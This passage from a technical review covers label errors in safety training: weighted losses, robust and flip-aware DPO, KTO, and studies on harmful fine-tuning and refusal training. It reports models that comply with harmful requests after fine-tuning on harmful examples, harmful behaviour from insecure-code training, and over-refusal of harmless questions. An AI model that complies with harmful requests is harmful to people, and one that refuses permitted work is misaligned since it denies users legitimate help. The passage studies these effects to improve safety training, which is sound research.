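Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. If a model can separate the two classes, training moves it towards the boundary with the widest gap on either side, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there. If the classes overlap, the weights help to determine the final boundary. For example, no model can fit two identical prompts with opposite labels, so their weights continue to matter.

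Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the experiment with cats and dogs. Networks trained with importance weights as far apart as 128:1 and 1:128 gave similar results by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation preserved some of the effect when the classes were equally common, but made no difference when they weren't. The effect of weighting doesn't always fade, though, since it corrected a ten-to-one imbalance in a small network on a toy dataset.

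Deleting examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network assigned more new pictures to the other, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't reverse this. The widest-gap boundary depends on where the training examples lie, not on how many copies there are of each. In theory, the effect of repeating unsafe examples should therefore fade like that of weighting them, while the effect of removing safe examples should last. This may be why changing the class ratios worked for Qwen3Guard.

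### Short training runs

Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded again, but for the most extreme weights this took more than 100 epochs. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and they rarely fine-tune any language model for hundreds. Byrd and Lipton had also turned off weight decay, a common setting that keeps parameters small, much as L2 regularisation does.

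The theory also suggests that the effect of weights can fade slowly. Xu, Ye and Ruan's upper bound on a linear model's distance from its final boundary shrinks with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so halving the bound can take a million steps instead of a thousand.

A guard fine-tuned for a few epochs will therefore probably respond to the error weights, though perhaps not fully. Larger models may fit their data in fewer passes than BERT, so the 100 epochs are not a reliable guide to how long the effect lasts in them.

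A developer can measure how much of the weight's effect remains after training by comparing a guard trained with the weight to one trained without it. By Elkan's formula, a weight of 10 should multiply the odds of "unsafe" by ten, which raises the log-odds by 2.3. If the log-odds on new texts rise by only 1, the effective weight is about 2.7. Moving the threshold avoids this problem because the operator does it after training.

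### One flip rate for preference pairs

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a wrong label swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a pair. The loss for each pair is −log *k*, where *k* is the model's confidence that the response labelled "chosen" is better. Each pair pushes the model towards that response with a strength proportional to 1 − *k*.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapt to pairs the corrected loss that Natarajan and colleagues gave for classifiers. If *e* is the probability that a pair is reversed, the robust loss is

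[(1 − *e*) × (loss as labelled) − *e* × (loss with the pair swapped)]/(1 − 2*e*)

Averaged over random reversals, this equals the DPO loss on the correctly labelled pair.

Suppose annotators reverse 20% of pairs, and the model is 90% confident in the correct order. Under plain DPO, a correct pair pushes the model the right way with a strength of 0.1, and a reversed pair pushes it the wrong way with a strength of 0.9. The average push is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1, so the model becomes less confident and eventually settles at 80% confidence. Under the robust loss, the strengths are about 0.43 and 1.23, and the average push is +0.1, the same as it would be with clean labels.

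An older method, conservative DPO, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. In this example, the trained model's confidence would settle at 68%, because the method allows for reversals already in the data.

Robust DPO needs more data as the flip rate *e* rises. In Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee, which covers a simplified class of models, the error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2*e*) and falls with the square root of the number of pairs. To get the same guarantee as with no flipped labels, the developer would need about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. As with classifiers, the loss can also fall without limit if the model memorises the labels.

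Chowdhury and colleagues report that their method handled reversed labels better than plain or conservative DPO on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations. The theory assumes that the developer knows *e*, but in practice *e* is tuned by cross-validation.

### Why a flip rate can't carry a cost

For single texts, the false-safe and false-unsafe rates can differ, and the right weight depends on both. For pairs of responses, one error rate is enough. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers annotators who make more mistakes when the second response is better than when the first is. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, so a developer can randomly reorder the responses within each pair, which makes both error rates equal to the overall error rate.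 If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators are always right about those but wrong about half of the others, both rates become 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

Shuffling evens out the error rates but doesn't spread the mistakes evenly over the content. Suppose the first response always comes from GPT-4 and annotators favour it regardless of quality. They then mislabel the pairs where GPT-4 did worse, and those pairs stay mislabelled after shuffling.

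Nishimori and colleagues use the result to justify a loss that doesn't require *e*. They choose a function for which the losses on a pair and on its reverse add up to a constant. Reversing a random share of the labels then shrinks the differences between models' average losses but doesn't change which model has the lowest, as long as *e* is below one half.

None of these losses takes account of what a reversal teaches the model. Two kinds of pair matter most for safety:

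| Request | Correct order | What a reversed pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal above harmful answer | Giving the harmful answer |
| Harmless | Helpful answer above refusal | Refusing needlessly |

Suppose a dataset has 500 harmful-request pairs and 500 others, and annotators reverse 75 of the harmful-request pairs and 25 of the others. In a second dataset of the same makeup, they reverse 25 harmful-request pairs and 75 others. Both datasets have a flip rate of 10%, so robust DPO applies the same correction to each. But if reversing a harmful-request pair does 10 units of damage and reversing any other pair does 1, the total damage is 775 units in the first dataset and 325 in the second.

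The weight therefore has to depend on whether the pair's request is harmful. Swapping the responses doesn't change that, so a developer can estimate separate flip rates for harmful-request and harmless-request pairs and multiply the loss on the harmful-request pairs by *r*.

Both steps matter when the model can't tell whether a request is harmful. At the start of DPO training, *k* is 50% for every pair, and the average push from each kind of pair is proportional to 1 − 2*e*. If annotators reverse 30% of harmful-request pairs and 10% of harmless-request pairs, a weight of 10 on the harmful-request pairs acts like a weight of 10 × 0.4/0.8 = 5. Correcting each kind of pair with its own flip rate restores the effective weight to 10.

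This requires labels on the requests, and those labels can also be wrong. It leaves out pairs that fit neither kind. By Kumar and colleagues' count, both responses are unsafe in 82% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Annotators are more likely to reverse some pairs than others. A different team, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, gives each pair its own flip rate. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the loss

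−log[(1 − *e*)*k* + *e*(1 − *k*)]

where a small logistic model estimates *e* from three properties of the pair: the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is, and the gap between the rewards the chat model implicitly gives them. The method trains this small model first, then alternates between updating it and the chat model.

FA-DPO's loss reduces the influence of labels to which the chat model assigns a low probability. If *k* is 10%, plain DPO pushes the model towards the label with a strength of 0.9, while FA-DPO pushes with a strength of 0.21 when *e* is 20% and not at all when *e* is 50%. When *e* is above 50%, FA-DPO treats the label as reversed and pushes the model towards the opposite label.

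The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, after the researchers reversed 20% or 40% of the training pairs. Accuracy is how often the trained model ranks correctly labelled pairs in the right order. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training, with ties counting as half a win.

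| Method | Accuracy, 20% reversed | Accuracy, 40% reversed | Win rate, 20% reversed | Win rate, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.9 | 65.0 | 62.9 | 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 75.2 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 56.1 |
| Robust DPO | 74.0 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| FA-DPO | 78.8 | 78.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |

FA-DPO was no less accurate with 40% of pairs reversed than with 20%, probably because the reversals were easy to recognise. Xu and colleagues reversed every pair that scored above 80% on another logistic model, built on the same kind of properties. FA-DPO could use only length in these tests, but length was enough to separate the reversed pairs clearly from the rest. Real annotators' mistakes are unlikely to follow such a regular rule. Robust DPO was also at a disadvantage, because it assumes that every pair is equally likely to be reversed.

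With the original labels, the advantage was smaller. For Pythia-1B, a smaller model, FA-DPO raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for plain DPO. The win rates are also erratic. Plain DPO's win rate rose from 56% to 65% when the share of reversed pairs increased from 20% to 30%.

Neither measure separates harmful answers from needless refusals, and neither do the estimated flip rates. A long harmful answer paired with a short refusal can have the same lengths as a long helpful answer paired with a short refusal. Adding the harmfulness of the request as a fourth property would let the estimated rates differ between these two cases, but the developer would still have to supply *r* as a separate weight.

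### Separate weights for good and bad answers

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each response as desirable or undesirable and give the two labels weights *D* and *U*:

- loss on a desirable response: *D* × [1 − σ(β × (gain − *z*))]
- loss on an undesirable response: *U* × [1 − σ(β × (*z* − gain))]

The gain is the same as in DPO, and the baseline *z* estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. Training raises the gain of desirable responses above *z* and lowers the gain of undesirable responses below *z*.

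The weights on desirable responses (*D*) and undesirable responses (*U*) are both 1 by default. When the numbers of examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. With 9,000 desirable responses, 1,000 undesirable ones and *D* = 1, *U* should be between 6 and 9. Even at *U* = 6, desirable responses have more total weight. The advice comes from benchmarks that mostly reward desirable responses. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that giving undesirable responses the larger total "may work better", which in this example means a *U* above 9.

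They didn't test that suggestion, but they did show that the weights affect a language model after a single epoch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of desirable and undesirable responses, keeping *U* at 1 and changing *D*:

| *D* | Maths problems (GSM8K) | Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
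| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Making undesirable responses count twice as much as desirable ones lowered the reasoning score by 22 points, so the effect of the weights clearly hadn't faded. Scores on two other benchmarks changed little. A developer who weights harmful answers more heavily should therefore check general ability as well as refusals. Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't measure harmfulness, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the heavier weight made the model less harmful.

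In another test, they discarded 90% of the desirable responses and raised *D* to 13.33. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data. This suggests that weights can compensate for imbalanced training data in a language model, which they failed to do in Byrd and Lipton's networks. But DPO is a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

KTO uses labels on single responses, so the false-safe and false-unsafe rates matter again. Suppose "desirable" means harmless, the weights are *D* = 1 and *U* = 10, and the labels have the error rates that Zhu and colleagues estimated for BeaverTails. A harmless response is labelled desirable 84.6% of the time, which contributes 0.846 × 1 = 0.846 towards writing it. It is labelled undesirable 15.4% of the time, which contributes 0.154 × 10 = 1.54 towards avoiding it. On average, the model therefore learns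 to avoid harmless responses. To make harmful responses count ten times as much as harmless ones, *U* should be about 3.5, the same weight as for a guard with these labels.

KTO has some protection against wrong labels, because a response has little influence once its gain is far from *z*. If the model has already learned to avoid a bomb recipe, so that the recipe's σ is 0.01, a false-safe label pushes about a twenty-fifth as hard as at the start of training, when σ is 0.5. Plain cross-entropy would push hardest here. The protection develops only as the model learns, and it equally weakens correct labels that conflict with what the model has learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may ignore difficult but necessary examples.

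### KTO in an image model

Dhoot and colleagues first trained GuardPaint's repainting model with KTO, because its loss-averse design seemed to suit a task where some errors are worse than others. They gave safe images a weight of 1, nudity 5 and violence 12.

The training failed. In the first version, the model put plain blue in the areas it was meant to repaint. When the researchers added penalties to keep the images realistic, it smudged hands and feet instead. In early runs, its scores for safe and unsafe images both stayed near 0.5 for the first 500 steps, so it wasn't learning to tell them apart. Dhoot and colleagues attribute this mainly to the random noise that image-model training adds deliberately. The noise changed the measured loss by about 0.1, while the loss differed by only about 0.01 between safe and unsafe images.

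They also argue that KTO can't properly represent one type of error being worse than the other, because its weights change the size of the loss but not its shape. They switched to binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which trains the model more like an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier. But BCO also treats the two classes symmetrically, and they kept the same weights, so the weights can't explain why KTO failed and BCO worked.

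With BCO, the model also began by smudging images. At step 1,000 it scored higher on unsafe images (0.77) than on safe ones (0.67), the reverse of what the researchers wanted. A steep penalty on large changes then discouraged smudging, and the model learned to paint clothing over nudity. By step 2,000 its score on safe images had reached 0.92.

The full GuardPaint system made attacks less successful. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one method of disguising prompts succeeded 7.0% of the time without GuardPaint and 1.8% with it. That result reflects the detector, the selection of repairs, and the repainting model together. The researchers varied how often the system checks an image and how many repairs it considers, but they did not report a comparison with equal class weights.

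## What each error does to harmfulness and helpfulness

Whether a false-safe label deserves more weight than a false-unsafe one depends partly on how much damage each does to the trained model. To measure this, researchers would ideally make two copies of a carefully checked safety dataset, mislabeling 10% of the harmful items as safe in one and 10% of the harmless items as unsafe in the other. They would then train the same model on each copy and measure both missed harms and false alarms.

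Nobody appears to have published this experiment for guard models, toxicity classifiers or chat models. Natarajan, Menon and their colleagues flipped the two labels at unequal rates, but in small general datasets. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) covers half of the design. It deals with sorting real objects from artefacts in telescope images, where missing a real object is worse than a false detection. The researchers relabelled some real objects as artefacts, but not the reverse.

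The evidence on safety data is therefore indirect. Some studies add harmful examples to a model's training data, and others vary the number of refusals.

### Harmful examples after safety training

In the best-known result, from *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, two chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests, on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Both models then complied with most of the 330 harmful requests in a separate test, so they had learned to comply with harmful requests in general. With 100 examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses that got the worst harmfulness rating rose from about 2% to 92%.

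In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of the kind a customer might submit, mostly maths problems, and replaced varying shares of them, up to half, with harmful requests and answers. The table gives the model's harmful score, where lower is safer.

| Safety training | No harmful examples | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
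| 1,000 examples, beforehand | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 5,000 examples, beforehand | 3.3 | 22.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| 10,000 examples, beforehand | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| 1,000 examples, in the same run | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 |

Increasing safety training tenfold before training on the customer's data cut the harmfulness score by two thirds when 10% of the customer's data was harmful, but by only about a tenth when half of it was. Mixing the safety data with the customer's data worked far better. The same 100 harmful examples raised the score by 43 points when the model trained on them after 1,000 safety examples, but by about one point when it trained on both sets together.

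The harmful examples had little effect on maths. When 1,000 safety examples came first, accuracy was 42.8% with no harmful data and 42.7% when half the data was harmful. In the combined run, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.0%, perhaps because the model saw half as many maths problems. A developer who checked only task accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of safety.

### Why scattered mistakes may do less damage

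Experiments with deliberately harmful data probably overstate the effect of ordinary labelling mistakes. In the main experiment by Qi and colleagues, every training example was harmful, so no examples counteracted them. A dataset with a false-safe rate of 10%, by contrast, has nine correct labels on harmful content for every wrong one.

Adding correct examples greatly reduces harmfulness. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests into the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful responses fell from 92% to 72% with 10 refusals, 26% with 50, and 23% with 100. Even the lowest of these rates is far above the 2% measured before fine-tuning.

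The combined run by Ham and colleagues is closer to a dataset with labelling mistakes. If all 1,000 of its safety examples were refusals of harmful requests, 100 harmful answers would make up 9% of the responses to harmful requests, close to the false-safe rate of 11.1% that Zhu and colleagues estimated for BeaverTails. At that share, the harmful score rose only from 0.9 to 2.0. It reached 4.3 at a share of 23% and 15.7 at 33%. If only half the safety examples were refusals, the three shares would be 17%, 38% and 50%, and the model would look even more resistant to mistakes.

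The severity of the mislabeled content also matters. Qi and colleagues checked by hand that all their examples were harmful, whereas annotators are more likely to mislabel borderline content, such as the insults in SafeRLHF. Training a model to write mild insults probably weakens its other refusals less than training it to give weapons advice.

But labelling mistakes can cluster, as in the earlier example of a drug dealer's code word. If nearly every harmful example on a subject is labelled safe, the training data for that subject resembles the purely harmful data more than the mixed data.

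### Harmful answers marked as preferred

Kumar and colleagues found that the preferred response in a PKU-SafeRLHF pair is often harmful itself. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects a trained model, using 14,016 of the dataset's prompts. The dataset's labels mark both responses as unsafe in 47% of its pairs. A toxicity classifier flagged only 8% of the preferred responses, which suggests it missed many harmful ones.

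Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, with DPO. One version used the responses that people had preferred and those they had rejected. Another kept the rejected responses but replaced the preferred ones with text that Alpaca had written under instructions such as avoiding harmful content. A third used human preferences from the full training set of 297,394 pairs. In the table, lower harmfulness and higher helpfulness are better. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, considering both harmfulness and helpfulness.

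| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Human-preferred responses | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| Self-written responses | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| Human-preferred, full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |

Replacing the preferred responses with self-written ones nearly doubled the reduction in harmfulness and avoided the loss of helpfulness. Duan and colleagues conclude that the human-preferred responses are noisy. But the self-written version had 11 preferred responses per prompt instead of one. The full human dataset reduced harmfulness slightly more despite its noise, so the quantity of data may explain much of the difference.

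A more informative experiment tests their own method, D²O, which trains the model to move away from each rejected response and towards several it wrote itself. When the model had instructions for writing those responses, the trained model's harmfulness fell from 1.36 to −4.27. Without the instructions, the self-written responses were more harmful, and the trained model's harmfulness fell only to 1.09. Using harmful responses as "good" examples may therefore have cancelled about 95% of the reduction. The safer examples also made the model slightly less helpful, by 0.7 points. The instructions made the self-written responses more varied as well as safer, which could account for part of the gap.

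The harmfulness scores come from a model trained on SafeRLHF. Pandit and colleagues found that a cost model trained on such data called most safe responses unsafe, so a score above zero doesn't necessarily mean a response is harmful. Comparisons between the trained models are more reliable, though some of the same bias may affect them too.

### What extra refusals do

Evidence about false-unsafe labels comes mostly from studies of how much refusal training a model gets. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a small set of safety examples made instruction-following models much safer, but too many made them overly cautious. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a benchmark of harmless questions that look dangerous to measure this caution in finished models. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 21.6%.

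Training data doesn't cause all of those refusals. A Mistral model fully refused only two of the 250 questions, but it fully refused 24 when its system prompt (the standing text that precedes a conversation) included safety instructions. Recent models refuse far fewer of these questions than Llama 2 did.

Kim and Kim (2026) give the clearest figures on the effect of varying the amount of refusal training in *Refuse without Refusal*. They fine-tuned four models that had no previous instruction training, using 1,024 ordinary examples and between 256 and 2,048 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the version shown here, each refusal was a short statement such as "I can't help with that." The table gives the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the models failed to answer properly, counting partial refusals as failures.

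| Refusals in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 52 | 44 | 50 | 69 |
| 512 | 68 | 52 | 60 | 72 |
| 1,024 | 76 | 57 | 58 | 76 |
| 2,048 | 84 | 59 | 60 | 80 |

The Llama and Qwen results for 1,024 refusals are identical on every measure, so one set may be a copying error.

The additional refusals prevented little harm because 256 already stopped nearly all compliance with plainly harmful requests. Going from 256 to 2,048 cut Llama's compliance on one harmful test set from 3% to 1% but raised false alarms on XSTest by 32 percentage points. With equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless questions of this type, the change would be worthwhile only if *r* were above 16.

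The wording of the refusals mattered as much as their number. When Kim and Kim removed the refusal statement and kept only the explanation of why the request was dangerous, Llama failed to answer 29% of the harmless questions after 256 examples and 30% after 2,048. It complied with 2% of the requests in the same harmful test set both times. Stock phrases seem to teach a model to react to words like "kill", while explanations seem to teach it to respond to what is wrong with the request.

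All of these refusals were correct responses to harmful requests. A false-unsafe label is probably worse than any one of them, because it can pair a refusal with a request that deserves an answer. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested this in chat models by adding refusals of harmless questions to the training data. The models then refused harmless questions that weren't in the data. However, the researchers counted only refusals that gave a reason. With handwritten refusals, this count fell as the share of bad examples rose, because the models switched to stock phrases without a reason. The count therefore doesn't show how total over-refusal changes with the number of errors.

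Over-refusal can be concentrated on one subject. In another experiment, Kim and Kim trained models on explanations but tied refusal statements to a single keyword. For Mistral, using "drug" as the keyword cut compliance with harmless questions containing that word from 82% to 62%, while compliance with those containing "kill" rose from 86% to 92%. A cluster of false-unsafe labels could have a similar effect.

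These experiments use large amounts of refusal training. With 1,024 ordinary examples, 256 refusals make up a fifth of the data. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) used a language model to check all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, for responses that didn't deliver what the user had asked for. It flagged 1.28% of the examples on all five passes and about 3% on any single pass. Many of the flagged examples were questions that couldn't be answered from the text provided, not needless safety refusals. A few scattered false-unsafe labels in such a dataset would probably have less effect than Kim and Kim's figures suggest.

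### Tracing lost safety to particular examples

Qi and colleagues found that correctly labelled, harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals, as did Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried to identify the examples responsible.

Their method uses each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. If an example's gradient resembles those of harmful responses, training on it may make the model more harmful, even if its text looks harmless. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, with those of 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe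 responses and trained three small models on the rest.

The table shows how often an automated attack got each model to produce harmful answers. For the last column, a language model rated the safety of each example's text, and the researchers removed the worst-rated 20%.

| Model | All data | Gradient filter | Text filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
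| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The gradient filter cut the attack's success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points, while the text filter barely changed it. Over-refusal and general ability usually stayed close to those of models trained on all the data, so the safety gain doesn't seem to come from refusing more requests in general.

If better safety labels had been enough to find the damaging examples, the text filter should have done better. The gradient filter removed many examples that no sensible annotator would call unsafe, including maths solutions with failed code and arithmetic problems worked through in prose. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but stress that they haven't established a cause. Giving unsafe labels more weight would not prevent damage from examples correctly labelled safe.

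The method has also had mixed success at recognising harmful influences. Training a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could distinguish the flawed code from similar secure code. A flawed example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time in one model but only 60.4% in another, compared with 50% by chance.

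The gradient filter relies on safety labels. If the error rates that Zhu and colleagues estimated for SafeRLHF apply to the 43,469 responses, and safe and unsafe responses are equally common, about one in eight responses labeled unsafe is harmless. These false-unsafe labels could make the filter remove useful examples. The small effect on general ability suggests this was not a serious problem.

### How the two effects grow

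Harmful examples produced the larger changes. After 1,000 safety examples, increasing the harmful share from zero to 30% raised the harmful score from 4.9 to 78.2. The largest change in Kim and Kim's table, Llama's rise from 52% to 84%, took 1,792 additional refusals. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because XSTest questions are designed to provoke refusals and the lowest amount of refusal training in the table had already caused many false alarms.

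Harmful examples raised the harmfulness score at different rates in different runs. With 1,000 safety examples beforehand, the first 100 harmful examples did the most damage, and the last 200 added less than two points. With 10,000, the first 100 added 14 points, the next 200 added 41, and the last 200 added 14. In the combined run, the score stayed low until there were many harmful examples. A developer who tested only the 10% level could conclude that false-safe labels were either disastrous or almost harmless, depending on the run.

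The effect of extra refusals usually levelled off. Successive doublings of the number of refusals raised Mistral's false-alarm rate by 8, 5 and then 2 percentage points. Gemma's rate hardly changed after 512 refusals, while Llama's was still rising at 2,048.

In these curves, differences of a few points between single training runs may be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model several times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed, and its harmfulness score after four epochs ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

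Developers can partly reverse both kinds of damage. Adding refusals to harmful training data restored much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety, though that experiment mixed the data during training and didn't repair a finished model. *FalseReject* (2025) reduced needless refusals by training models on examples that contrast safe and unsafe contexts. The models lost little general ability, and those that were already fairly safe became slightly safer. Over-refusal may be easier to repair, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

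But adding answers to harmless questions isn't always enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to distinguish harmful prompts from 250 harmless ones that resembled them. The model did best with two or three harmful prompts for every harmless one. With equal numbers, the harmful prompts weren't varied enough for the model to learn the difference. At five to one, the harmful prompts dominated the training.

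The starting model also matters. After training on 256 refusals, Mistral failed to answer 44% of the harmless questions and Qwen 69%. The order of training can change the result too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both.

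### From model errors to label errors

None of these experiments measures *r*, but they give some idea of how many model errors a wrong label causes. To compare the damage from one false-safe label with the damage from one false-unsafe label, a developer needs two more ratios:

*r* × (rise in miss rate per false-safe label ÷ rise in false-alarm rate per false-unsafe label) × (harmful requests ÷ similar-looking harmless requests)

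This assumes that false-safe labels cause only missed harms and false-unsafe labels cause only false alarms.

The existing results give a very wide range for the first of the two ratios. If we treat Ham and colleagues' harmful score as the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers, their first 100 harmful examples raised the miss rate by 0.43 percentage points each when 1,000 safety examples came first, but by only 0.011 points each in the combined run. Going from 256 to 512 refusals raised the false-alarm rate of Kim and Kim's Llama model by about 0.063 points per added refusal. The ratio is therefore about 7 when the safety examples came first and 0.18 in the combined run.

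With *r* = 10 and equal numbers of harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones, a false-safe label would do 69 times as much damage as a false-unsafe label in the first case and 1.8 times as much in the second. With ten harmless requests for every harmful one, those figures would fall to 6.9 and 0.18. The false-unsafe label would then do more damage in the second case, even though each missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

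These are only illustrations. Kim and Kim's refusals were correct, but refusing a harmless question would probably cause more false alarms, which would lower all four figures. Scattered false-safe labels on borderline content would also lower them, while a severe harm that annotators consistently miss would raise them.

Extra checks on safe labels are therefore most justified late in fine-tuning, when a model that already refuses harmful requests learns to imitate new answers from data with few refusals. At that stage, even 100 harmful answers can do great damage. The checks are less justified when many correct labels on similar content accompany the mistakes. Developers could estimate the ratio for their own data by reversing a few hundred labels in each direction, training on each version with several random seeds, and measuring both missed harms and false alarms. Glass and Miron's labels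 would help with part of this for general instruction data, because researchers can use them to control how many non-answers a model trains on.
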